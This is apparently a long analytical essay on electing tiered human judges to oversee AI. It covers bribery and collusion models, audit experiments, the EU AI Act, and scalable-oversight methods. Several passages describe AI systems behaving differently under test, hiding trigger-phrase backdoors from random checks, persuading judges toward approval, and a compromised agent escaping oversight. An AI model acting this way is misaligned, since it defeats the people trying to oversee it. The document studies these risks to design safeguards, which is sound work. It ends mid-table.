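The main argument for the change is cost. *Ongkos Pilkada Kabupaten/Kota Tembus Rp 50 M, Pemilihan Lewat DPRD Layak Dikaji* (Taufan, 2026) puts the cost of a direct election in one district or city at over 50 billion rupiah, or roughly $3 million. Deddy Sitorus, a politician from the rival party PDI-P, retorted that the country could draw lots if it wanted something cheap, as CNN Indonesia's *Deddy PDIP Kritik Pilkada Lewat DPRD* (2026) reported on 5 December.

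The public strongly prefers direct elections. An opinion article in The Jakarta Post (2026) cites a poll from August 2025 in which 94.2% wanted to elect regents and mayors directly, and another from December 2025 in which 77.3% supported direct local elections. Different organisations ran the two polls, so support may not have fallen.

This suggests that people resent losing a direct vote they already have. A pyramid for AI would not take one away, since the public does not currently elect anyone to judge AI systems. It might still look like a way to limit ordinary people's influence, especially if a government proposed it instead of a referendum on AI that many people wanted.

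### From one middle tier to a pyramid for AI

The Senate evidence is the most encouraging for tiered delegation because it suggests that informed intermediaries can hold an official to account more closely than the public can. But the intermediaries apply their own standard, and a pyramid of delegates has more points at which that standard can drift.

Suppose that each tier's view of acceptable risk typically differs by one unit from that of the tier below. American voters were one such gap away from the legislators who chose their senators, while the public is five gaps away from tier 6, which chooses the judges of AI. If the differences are random and partly cancel out, the public and tier 6 will typically differ by about 2.2 units. If the differences all go the same way, perhaps because people enthusiastic about technology are more willing to serve, the total is five units. A tier-6 group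 could then hold its judge firmly to a standard that most of the public would reject.

Voters can also see the results of ordinary public services, such as a new road, more easily than those of AI oversight. Even so, the directly elected heads in Brandenburg apparently made a difference only on a problem that voters cared about strongly. A closer link to voters might therefore encourage judges of AI to favour work that looks impressive over work that makes systems safer.

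Expert intermediaries are more useful for overseeing AI than they were for choosing senators, because most voters could form some opinion of a senator but cannot assess a technical safety test. This larger gap in knowledge also makes it harder for the public to notice when the intermediaries serve themselves. Everyone in the Maharashtra villages seemed to know who was really in charge, but people several tiers below a judge of AI might have no idea.

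These studies also compare one middle tier with none, so they cannot show whether more tiers would add to the effects of the first, cancel them or leave them unchanged.

A trial could answer part of that question at moderate cost. Organisers could randomly assign communities to choose a judge by direct vote, through one middle tier, through two, or by lot. All the judges would receive the same training and then look for planted flaws in the same 20 AI cases. If judges catch 70% of flaws on average and their true rates have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the trial would need about 125 judges per method for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two methods. With groups of ten, choosing one judge through two middle tiers takes 1,000 people, so testing that method would require 125,000 participants. Testing one middle tier would require only 12,500, so it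 makes sense to start there.

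## Capture and collusion, by people and by AI systems

In Maharashtra, landowners who held no office controlled village presidents. A company that wanted lenient oversight could similarly try to control the judges of its AI by offering them money, a well-paid job or an easier working life. Constituents might never find out, because they depend on the judges for much of what they know about the company.

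### Why supervisors side with the people they supervise

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed this problem by placing a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The supervisor sees how well the agent works and reports to the principal. In a pyramid overseeing AI, the agent is the developer, the supervisor is the judge, and the principal is the judge's group in tier 6, acting for the public.

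If nobody could make secret deals, the principal could pay the supervisor a fixed salary. The supervisor would have no reason to lie, and the principal could reward or punish the agent according to the supervisor's report.

In one of Tirole's examples of collusion, an engineer checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces, while the principal sees only that the pieces arrive. If the principal pays less when the engineer reports faults, the engineer and the worker both gain by hiding the faults and sharing the money. Paying them extra for reported faults would not help, since they could make faulty pieces on purpose. In this extreme case the engineer's reports are worthless, but they become useful again if the principal can observe something related to quality, such as a later accident or a planted flaw that the engineer should have caught.

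The reward for collusion is often something other than money. Tirole notes that a foreman who covers for his workers gets a quiet workshop in return, and that defence contractors give jobs to officials they have dealt with. A contractor can always say it hired an official for their talent, so nobody can prove there was a deal.

Tirole also explains why a supervisor is more likely to side with the agent than with the principal. The agent, unlike the principal, usually knows what the supervisor saw, and can therefore tell whether the supervisor has kept a promise to hide it. The supervisor may also have worked with the agent for longer than with the principal. A judge who met the same company's engineers every month could easily get to know them better than the judge's own constituents.

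The principal and the supervisor can also collude against the agent. Judges and constituents might treat a developer unfairly, for instance because a rival company had won them over, so a strict verdict does not prove independence.

### What it costs to keep a judge honest

Suppose a developer would lose an amount G if a judge reported a serious flaw. It would spend up to G to keep the judge quiet. The judge gains less than the developer spends, because secret favours are an inefficient way to pay someone. If each dollar spent is worth k dollars to the judge, silence is worth at most kG. A reward R for reporting a flaw therefore prevents the deal if

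R ≥ kG.

With G at $10 million and k at 0.5, the reward must be at least $5 million. If one system in 20 has such a flaw, a $5 million reward costs an average of $250,000 per system reviewed.

Rechecks make the reward cheaper. If there is a chance q that somebody else later finds the hidden flaw, the developer can expect to save only (1 − q)G by keeping the judge quiet, and the judge risks a penalty L. The condition becomes

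R ≥ k(1 − q)G − qL.

| Safeguards | Reward needed for each reported flaw | Average reward per system reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $250,000 |
| 20% chance of a recheck, and a $2 million penalty | $3.6 million | $180,000 |
| The same, with favours worth only 10 cents on the dollar | $400,000 | $20,000 |

The last row makes the biggest difference. Organisers could lower k by banning judges from working for AI companies for several years after they stop judging, and by examining their finances. These rules would deter some able candidates, especially engineers who expect to return to the industry.

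The reward for reporting a flaw must also not exceed the developer's loss. Otherwise, the developer and whoever claims the reward could plant a flaw, report it and split the profit.

A judge can also agree not to inspect at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) added this possibility to Tirole's model. In the example without rechecks, a developer that doesn't know whether its system has a flaw expects to lose $500,000 from an inspection that would certainly find one. It could therefore offer the judge favours worth $250,000 to skip the inspection, and the judge would also save the cost of inspecting. To prevent this, the reward must rise from $5 million to $5.4 million if inspecting costs the judge $20,000, or to $9 million if it costs $200,000. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the principal can ignore such deals when inspection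 costs little and is likely to reveal something.

Few governments would pay a judge millions of dollars for one report. Tirole expects organisations that fear collusion to rely on impersonal rules instead. If a system that fails any test on a fixed list can never win approval, a judge cannot offer leniency in return for a bribe. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that giving the middle layers of an organisation more freedom can prevent collusion between managers and workers. Both arguments are theoretical. A fixed list alone would work badly for AI, because systems change quickly and developers would learn to pass the listed tests. Judges could instead be allowed to be stricter than the list but not more lenient. They might then demand favours in return for not being strict, so they should have to give written reasons for any refusal,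 which a second panel can review.

### Whether a smaller top tier is cheaper to capture

The larger the top tier, the more judges a developer has to win over for a majority. The table uses an assumed bribe of $100,000 per judge and an assumed 10% chance that each judge reports the offer.

| Judges | Votes needed | Total price | Chance that nobody reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $100,000 | 90% |
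| 5 | 3 | $300,000 | 73% |
| 21 | 11 | $1.1 million | 31% |
| 100 | 51 | $5.1 million | 0.5% |

Even $5.1 million is a small sum for a large AI company, so the main protection is the difficulty of keeping 51 people quiet. Organisers with a fixed budget could pay the members of a small tier more, which would make each one more expensive to bribe, but a conspiracy of three people would still be easier to hide than one of 51.

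The developer may not need to approach so many judges. If 45 of the 100 already favour approval, six more are enough, and there is a 53% chance that none of the six reports the offer. Winning over six judges is also far easier than taking over the pyramid from below, which would require at least 2.4 million well-placed supporters.

A conditional offer could cost even less. Suppose the developer promises every judge who votes for approval $110,000 if their vote decides the result and $1,000 if it doesn't. A judge who would change the result for $100,000 does better by voting for approval either way. But if all 100 judges accept, no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays only $100,000 in total. The offer works on judges who would not mind casting a dishonest vote that changes nothing. It fails if each dishonest vote carries a risk of punishment that outweighs $1,000, or if the developer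 cannot see how people voted.

Secret votes would help against bribery, but constituents need to know how their judge voted to decide whether to recall them. There seems to be no clean way to have both. Publishing the votes and relying on rechecks seems better, since unnoticed incompetence is probably more common than bribery.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested several remedies together in a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India. The auditors who inspected factories faced the same temptation as Tirole's supervisor, because each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The experiment did not involve people choosing delegates or judging AI.

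The old system already had strict safeguards on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors apparently didn't take all the measurements.

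The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 plants for a new system with four changes:

- A lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

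Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that only 41% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit, and the new system reduced this to about 5%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants with the new rules. This suggests that the rules changed how auditors behaved and did not merely attract more honest ones.

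Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants. However, Duflo and colleagues found a clear reduction only in water pollution, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the average fall to 0.11 standard deviations.

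The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit, so the others had little reason to clean up. Honest reports about AI would probably have a similarly narrow effect if developers expected serious penalties only for the worst failures.

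The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it at random. The old system may also have been so weak that almost any independent auditor would have improved it. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

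The new system cost about $1,300 more per plant, against a very rough estimate of $7,300 in benefits. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment across the state, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. Inspecting plants more often worked less well. According to a grant summary on Grantome, it improved compliance modestly and at high cost, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

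Judgments about AI safety would be harder to recheck than pollution readings from a chimney. A second engineer can repeat a reading, but two honest experts may disagree about whether a system is safe. Rechecks of judges would work best on planted flaws and on plain facts, such as whether a judge reported the test results correctly.

### The Russian soviets

The soviets were workers' councils that first appeared in Russia during the revolution of 1905. After the revolution of 1917, local soviets elected delegates to regional ones, and so on up to a national Congress of Soviets. In principle, voters could instruct their delegates and recall them at any time, much as in the pyramids that Shalom and others propose.

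In practice, the Bolshevik party soon took control of the soviets. By one account, it disbanded all nineteen city soviets elected in the spring of 1918, after workers gave majorities to rival socialist parties. In 1921 sailors at the Kronstadt naval base demanded new elections to the soviets, and the Red Army crushed their rebellion. The party banned factions among its own members that same year. The soviets continued to meet, but party leaders made the important decisions.

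This does not show that tiered councils are especially easy to capture. Russia was in a civil war, and some opposition parties took up arms against the government. Historians disagree about how far the war explains one-party rule, and some argue that ordinary people kept a real say in local matters. Direct election offered no better protection against a party willing to use force, since the Bolsheviks also shut down the directly elected Constituent Assembly after its first meeting.

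Voting rules alone cannot protect a pyramid that oversees AI. Courts and police would also have to enforce its verdicts, even when a government wanted a system that the judges had rejected.

### Burundi's election in 1954

Burundi, then under Belgian rule, chose a national council through seven stages of elections in 1953 and 1954. Hutus made up most of the population, but their share of the seats fell at every level.

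| Council | Members | Hutu share of all members | Hutu share of elected members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-chiefdoms (lowest) | 3,789 | 60% | 69% |
| Chiefdoms | 272 | 26% | 29% |
| Territories | 92 | 17% | 24% |
| National (highest) | 31 | 13% | 0% |

In the lower three levels, all the unelected members were Tutsis. The decline is even steeper among elected members, so the unelected seats do not explain it. The four Hutus on the national council appear in the figures as unelected.

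Counting votes in tiers does not explain it either, since in Galam's model a 69% majority would grow at each level. The likelier cause is the power of the local chiefs through whom Belgium governed. Few of them were Hutu, and delegates may have deferred to them or feared them. The largest drop came between the two lowest levels. The figures can't separate the effect of the tiers from that of colonial rule, and a direct election under the same chiefs might also have produced a mostly Tutsi council.

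Burundi's figures do show an easy way to look for capture. A pyramid's organisers could publish what share of each tier has financial ties to AI companies. If that share rose from 5% of the public to 30% of tier 6, the organisers would have good reason to investigate. The increase might simply reflect that people with ties know more about AI, but the judges should still explain it to the public.

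### When the AI or its developer is the one seeking control

Unlike a factory owner, an AI developer knows far more about its systems than the judges do and controls much of the evidence. Gujarat's plants knew when auditors would visit, so they could have run their pollution filters only on those days. A developer could likewise prepare a system for known tests, and the system itself might behave differently if it detected a test.

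Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, looked for weak points an attacker might use to defeat human oversight, treating it like a computer application. This method is called *threat modelling*. They argue that adding human overseers gives attackers a new target. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often such attacks happen or succeed.

Ditz and colleagues build on four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers must understand the system well enough, be able to intervene, control their own actions and want to do the job properly. An attacker can target any of these. False information undermines overseers' understanding, threats take away control over their own actions, and bribery changes what they want. The attackers might be criminals or foreign governments. A powerful AI agent that someone had already compromised might also try to escape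 oversight.

General defences include secure communications, training, audits and practice attacks. A pyramid would have to concentrate these on its judges, their constituents in tier 6 and the people who keep its records, because it could not train millions of part-time delegates to the same standard. It would also help if users of an AI system could report problems directly to the judges, as in Ditz and colleagues' model, so that the developer could not filter every complaint.

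#### Persuasion without a bribe

An AI system can also win over a judge without any deal. A system trained to gain approval might learn which reports judges like, without intending to deceive them, much like the AI that only seemed to grasp a ball with its robot claw.

Tirole's remedies don't work well when a judge sincerely believes a misleading report. There is no secret payment to find, and a reward for reporting flaws cannot help if the judge sees none. The effort needed to mislead judges also no longer depends on how many there are, because a persuasive report takes the same work to produce whether one person reads it or a hundred do.

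The Habermas Machine's statements were popular, and AI explanations were persuasive in the experiments that Lumbroso cites. Both findings suggest that AI-written text can sway people. Neither involved trained judges deciding whether to approve the system that was talking to them, so the findings show that the risk is plausible but don't show how large it is.

Even a small persuasive effect could matter in a close vote. If 45 of 100 judges would approve a dangerous system anyway, and the system's reports persuaded one in ten of the other 55, the vote would be split roughly evenly.

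Other people could also use AI to influence delegates. US intelligence agencies have found that fake audio works better than fake video in influence campaigns, and that impersonating lesser-known people works better than impersonating famous ones. Most delegates in a pyramid would be unknown outside their groups. A fake voice message of a delegate admitting to taking a bribe might be enough to start a recall, so groups should hear from the delegate in person before they vote.

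### When every tier uses the same assistant

Judges would almost certainly use AI assistants to read long technical files. Their constituents might use the same assistants to understand the verdict, and auditors might use them to check it. If the assistants made a mistake, each tier would then repeat it while appearing to confirm the others' work.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of serious flaws, the judge's group misses 20% of those, and an outside auditor misses 30% of the ones the group missed. Only 0.6% of serious flaws get past all three. If all three instead rely completely on the same AI assistant, and it misses 10% of serious flaws, 10% get past them all.

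Having many judges doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 judges would each be right 80% of the time on their own. A majority of them would almost never be wrong. But if they all consult an assistant that is wrong in 5% of cases, and half of them always accept its answer, about 60 judges vote for the wrong answer whenever the assistant is wrong. The majority is then wrong in nearly 5% of all cases. If the judges were instead split evenly among three assistants that made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases.

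Real assistants would not be fully independent, because companies train them on similar data and by similar methods. Organisers could test how often different assistants miss the same planted flaws before relying on several. Judges could also write down a first opinion before asking an assistant, and a few rechecks could use no AI. These steps take time, and people working without an assistant would miss some things that it would find. As with summaries, the company under review should not supply the assistant.

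### Safeguards and what they cost

Choosing overseers at random makes them hard to bribe in advance. Ancient Athens drew its large juries by lot on the day of the trial, which left little time to approach jurors. If 100 judges of AI were drawn by lot from the public, a bloc with 30% support would win a majority of the seats only about once in 100,000 draws.

Randomly drawn people would be less competent. They would also depend heavily on whoever briefed them, so a developer could try to capture the briefers instead. Supporters of electing officials by citizen jury cite the Intelligence Squared debates, in which 32% of the audience switched sides on average after hearing the speakers, as a sign that people can learn quickly. The switching could equally mean that a skilled speaker can sway them. Requiring jurors to pass a test first would give power to whoever wrote or marked it, as happened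 in the United States when officials used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting.

Lotteries and elections can be combined. From 1268 to 1797, Venice chose its head of state by alternating between them, although only nobles could take part. In a pyramid, groups could elect delegates up to tier 6, and a lottery could then pick one member of each tier-6 group as its judge. In the earlier illustration where groups choose fairly well, this would lower the judges' average competence from 3.7 to 3.2 standard deviations above the public's. The benefit is that a developer that controlled six members of a group could remove its judge but could not choose the replacement. Maharashtra's landowners relied on the power to choose replacements.

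A lottery can also assign cases to judges, with less loss of competence. Suppose a random panel of nine judges decides each case and a developer has secretly won over 20 of the top tier's 100 judges. Its allies would have a majority on about 1.5% of panels. The full tier would always outvote them, so panels are slightly riskier, but the developer would not know in advance which judges to approach. The top tier could save time by using panels for routine cases and still decide the most dangerous ones as a full group.

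Rotating judges makes long friendships with developers less likely. Tirole argues that informal deals depend on both sides expecting to meet again, and gives this as a reason to use outside consultants and to move officials between posts. But Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from filing false reports while the plants they audited still paid them. Frequent moves also waste knowledge, since a judge may need months to understand a complex system. A judge who will soon leave office might also be more interested in a job at an AI company. Moving judges between developers every two or three years would be better than shortening their time in office.

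Separate funding removes the developer's direct financial control over the people who check its work. Each developer could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, whatever the verdict. In Gujarat, the fixed payment was almost twice the old price of an audit, partly because auditors now had to do the work. Whoever runs the fund could pressure the judges, so the law should set the budget several years ahead.

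Rival groups make collusion riskier, because each can expose the other. Two panels could examine the same system without communicating, and either could earn a bonus by proving a flaw the other had missed. A developer would have to pay each panel more than that panel could earn by exposing the deal. Xiong extends Tirole's model in a student term paper and finds that a second supervisor alongside the first always saves the principal money, but that adding further levels above a supervisor's own supervisor is never worthwhile. A term paper is weak evidence, but the result is a reason to consider paying for a second panel before adding another tier.

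Using two panels roughly doubles the cost of judging. The panels might also exaggerate small flaws to win the bonus, so an independent expert would have to confirm each flaw. Rival panels would make sense only for systems that could do great harm. For everything else, random assignment, central payment and rechecks are the best place to start, since they have worked together in practice. Fully repeating one review in five would add about 20% to the cost of reviewing.

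## The top tier, where people judge the AI itself

In most of a pyramid, people choose, watch and pay other people. At the top, the judges face an AI system whose work may be beyond any of them. Some people already have a job like this, although no group of peers elected them.

### From European voters to a recruiter

The European Union's AI Act creates one such chain. Voters elect the European Parliament, and national governments form the Council. The two bodies pass the law together, and authorities in each country enforce it. If a company uses AI to rank job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use, the developer must build the system so that people can oversee it. The employer must then assign someone to oversee it, such as the recruiter who reads the ranked list.

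Under Article 14 of the Act, as published in 2024, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that people tend to trust such systems too readily, override its recommendations and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not define how much competence is enough, and it does not clearly require anyone to test whether the oversight works.

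These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), rules for listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for the technical standards developers need. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management.

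Voters can replace their members of parliament at the next election, but they cannot dismiss the recruiter. The employer, which bought the system to save work, also picks the person who checks it, much as factories in Gujarat once picked their own auditors. The recruiter sees every ranking but can only reject them one at a time. Only the national authority can take the system off the market, however, and it sees few of the rankings.

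Under the 2024 text, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or appoint outside experts to do it. These evaluators are the closest equivalent to a top tier. Several appointments separate them from the public, and no group of constituents follows their work.

### Whether a person at the end of the chain helps

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidelines from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely by itself, as the EU's data protection law does. An agency can get around such a rule by adding an official who approves whatever the machine recommends.

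Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. The policies also make faulty systems look safe and let their makers blame the official who missed the error. Most of these systems were simpler than today's AI, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. More capable systems make fewer obvious mistakes, which probably makes the official's task harder.

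Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result. The criticism therefore applies to the recruiter more than to a top tier that decides whether recruiters should use the system. But a pyramid could create the same false sense of security on a larger scale, since a verdict that seems to come from 100 million people would be hard to question even if the judges had not understood the system.

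Green would replace this kind of oversight with *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. First, a government agency must write a report justifying the use of an algorithm for the decision in question, with evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do so effectively and that it improves their decisions. The agency then publishes the report and may not use the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved it.

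The second stage needs someone who can assess the evidence, and most of the public cannot. A pyramid's top tier could do this for them. But by Green's standard, the top tier would first have to show that its judgement is good, for example by finding planted flaws.

Democracies offer a further idea, which is to design an institution as if its office-holders might be incompetent or corrupt, so that people have good reason to trust it. For AI oversight, this leads to six rules:

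- Overseers must justify their role with evidence that they can do the job.
- They serve for limited periods.
- They decide in groups.
- No single body holds all the powers.
- People can appeal against decisions and take overseers to court.
- Overseers work in the open.

Pyramids already follow several of these rules. The right of appeal is the least developed. People harmed by an approved system, and developers whose systems the top tier rejects, should be able to ask a separate body to review the decision.

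The AI Act applies the rule about groups in one narrow area. When a remote identification system, such as a camera that picks out faces in a crowd, reports a match, at least two people must usually confirm it separately before anyone acts on it. If two people each accept 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones, and they judge independently, they will both confirm 64% of true matches and 4% of false ones.

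| Who must confirm | True matches accepted | False matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 20% |
| Two people, who must both agree | 64% | 4% |
| A majority of three people | 90% | 10% |

A majority vote among three people makes fewer errors overall, but requiring two people to agree lets fewer false matches through. Wrongly approving an AI system that could do great harm is usually worse than wrongly delaying it, so it may be better for the top tier to require more than a simple majority for approval.

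### The limit of selection

Rules like these help people use their judgement well, but neither rules nor selection can take it beyond what the best people can do. Perfectly selecting the 100 best judges from 100 million people would produce a top tier about 5.0 standard deviations above the public's average. Searching a billion people would raise this only to about 5.4, whereas AI systems improve with each new model.

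This ceiling applies to questions of fact. On questions of value, people are the source of the answer, so an AI cannot know better than everyone what people want. It might still predict what they would say. But even if it could reliably forecast a panel's verdicts, the panel would still be needed to check the forecasts against real verdicts, and people who see a forecast might change their minds. People are also inconsistent, and their answers depend on the wording of the question, so a top tier should ask about the same value in several ways before treating the answer as settled.

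For questions of fact beyond any one person's ability, judges have three main options. They can bring together specialists who each know a different part, look for claims that are easier to check than to produce, or get help from other AI systems.

### Specialists who rule out wrong answers

A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that the problem is not the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* uses such judgments to measure how often an AI system is right. Each question has K possible answers, each covered by a different specialist. For each question, the organisers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer they cover is correct. The specialist's reply either identifies the correct answer or rules out just one of the K.

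Let q be the share of the "no" questions on which the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. The estimate of its accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

The formula depends on choosing the specialist at random. If there are four answers, three are wrong, so a mistaken AI has a one-in-three chance of giving the answer that the specialist ruled out. The total number of mistakes is therefore about three times the number of times this happens.

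Suppose four specialists share 400 questions about which hospital department should treat a patient. They say yes to about 100 and no to about 300. On 30 of those 300, the AI chose the department the specialist ruled out, so q is 0.9 and the AI's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%.

A no carries less information than a yes, so this estimate has a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. The 100 questions with a yes provide another estimate, with a standard error of 4.6 points. Combining the two, with more weight on the more precise one, lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. The standard error would have been 2.3 points if somebody had known the right answer to all 400 questions, but this method doesn't require such a person.

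The researchers tested it on questions with known answers and generated the yes and no replies by computer, so no specialists took part. On a large set of medical abstracts, the combined method estimated a model's accuracy at 69.7%, close to the 70.4% they got from ordinary answers, and reduced the standard error from about 1.0 to 0.7 points. On a small set of difficult science questions, it estimated 65.1% accuracy, while the model scored 59.5% on the full set.

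The method was least precise when there were many possible answers and the model was often wrong. On 496 Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the estimate based only on ruled-out answers had a standard error of about 16 points. The researchers also used their estimates to guide an automated search for better AI agents. The resulting agents beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks, which suggests that partial human knowledge may help to train AI systems as well as evaluate them.

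Real specialists would make mistakes. If those in the hospital example wrongly said no to one in ten questions whose answer was in their own field, the estimate from ruled-out answers would drop from 70% to about 64%. The lower estimate would at least make judges more cautious.

More basically, the method estimates how often a system is right but does not identify its mistakes. It also needs a fixed list of answers, and "is this system safe?" has no such list. Specialists could each rule out one kind of danger, such as help with making weapons, but a danger that arises only from combining two fields might not be assigned to anyone.

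Groups that each promote their most impressive member might send 40 software engineers and no doctors to the top tier, because no group can see whom the others are choosing. This is another reason to prefer judges who are good at questioning experts, since they can hire specialists for each case.

### Claims that are easier to check than to produce

A sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) examines when a person can use this difference to judge a claim from an AI system that knows far more than they do. Its model builds on *interactive proofs*, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover and accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks.

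The main example is an AI system's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two places at once, then repeatedly picks one at random and asks the AI to show that the schedule meets it. The organiser accepts the claim after enough successful checks, and rejects it if a requirement fails or time runs out first.

Three quantities determine how reliable the verdict is:

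- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, every check that the person gets wrong lets a false claim through. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most

1 − c(1 − q),

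and its chance of passing n checks is at most that number to the power n. A true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least (ac)<sup>n</sup>. Zhang and colleagues prove that both limits hold even if mistakes in one check are linked to mistakes in another, and that the limit on false claims holds even if the AI adapts its answers to earlier questions.

More checks therefore catch more false claims but make it more likely that a true claim fails by accident. The table assumes that each check catches a false claim half the time, that the AI always answers adequately, and that the person carries out 95% of checks correctly.

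| Checks | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 95% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |

Several small checks can still be better than one large one, because people make fewer mistakes on small tasks. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a person checking the product of two large grids of numbers. The person can repeat the whole multiplication or test the result against a random column of zeros and ones, which is much quicker and exposes a wrong result at least half the time. The researchers aimed to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. Five quick tests kept these rates to at most 3.3% and 8.9%, while repeating the multiplication guaranteed only 6.2% for each, which is above the 5% target. These results depend on assumptions about how tiring each method is. When the researchers halved the assumed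 burden of the full multiplication, it met both targets too.

Whether this helps with AI safety depends mostly on what share of the possible tests would reveal a fault. Half of all possible quick tests reveal a wrong multiplication, so a few are enough. Only one test in 1,000 reveals a single conflict among 1,000 scheduling requirements. Even a person who checked perfectly would need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of finding it, so going through the whole list would be easier. An AI system that misbehaves only when it sees one particular phrase is like the schedule. Random questions from judges would almost certainly miss the fault, and nobody can list every phrase to check them all.

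Dividing an argument into steps also creates problems. In experiments from 2020 that Zhang and colleagues cite, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judges caught some bad steps, but their opinions varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method with one language model questioning another, not with people. The answers that the questioning model accepted without revision were more accurate for only some pairs of models.

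When an AI agent acts all day, judges have no single claim to check. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* uses the example of an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. If the researcher approved every message, the secretary would save no time. If the researcher only looked at patterns afterwards, the secretary might already have sent a confidential result to a journalist.

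The proposed solution is for the researcher to set rules in advance for what the agent may do, what matters most and when it must stop and ask. The researcher then inspects the records and improves the rules. A top tier could do the same for a whole class of agents, for instance by requiring them to stop before spending above a fixed amount. People can understand a rule like this even if they cannot follow the agent's reasoning, but they still have to find out whether the agent obeys it. The argument is philosophical, with no test of how well such rules work.

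### Judges with AI assistants

AI can also directly raise the limit on what people can judge by helping them to judge. Evidence from human experiments, much of which Zhang and colleagues review, suggests that the kind of help matters a great deal.

A model's explanations are a risky kind of help. In a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, people who checked facts using a language model's explanations worked faster but accepted wrong answers when the explanations were convincing. Critiques seem more useful. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws they would otherwise have missed.

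Experiments with debates also suggest that criticism helps judges. They compared debates, in which two AI or human advisers argue for opposite answers, with a setup in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. Judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who had to defend a wrong answer half of the time. Many of the human judges' errors with a single adviser arose because the adviser had hidden the relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to reveal.

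The timing of the advice also matters. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think for themselves, for example by giving their own answer first, than when they only received an explanation. Fok and Weld argued in 2024 that AI advice improves people's decisions only if it makes the recommendation easier to verify. That would explain many of these results, since a critique points to something a person can check, while a fluent explanation may not.

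These participants mostly judged short questions or texts, not whether to approve a powerful AI system. Still, the findings suggest giving the top tier one assistant that argues for approval and another that argues against.

People and AI systems could also divide the cases. Suppose an AI checker is right on 95% of routine cases and 60% of unusual ones, while people are right on 80% and 75%. If one case in five is unusual, the AI alone is right 88% of the time and people alone 79%. Giving the routine cases to the AI and the unusual ones to people raises accuracy to 91%. The gain depends on recognising unusual cases in advance, because any that look routine would go to the AI.

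### Trusted AI systems that oversee stronger ones

Judges could go further and rely on nested scalable oversight, a chain of increasingly strong AI overseers. Engels used games played only by AI systems to estimate how often such a chain would work. In each game, an overseer tried to catch or stop its opponent.

The estimates use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. Engels gave each model a general rating, based on a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for its skill on each side of each game. The table shows the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the strongest system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

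| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
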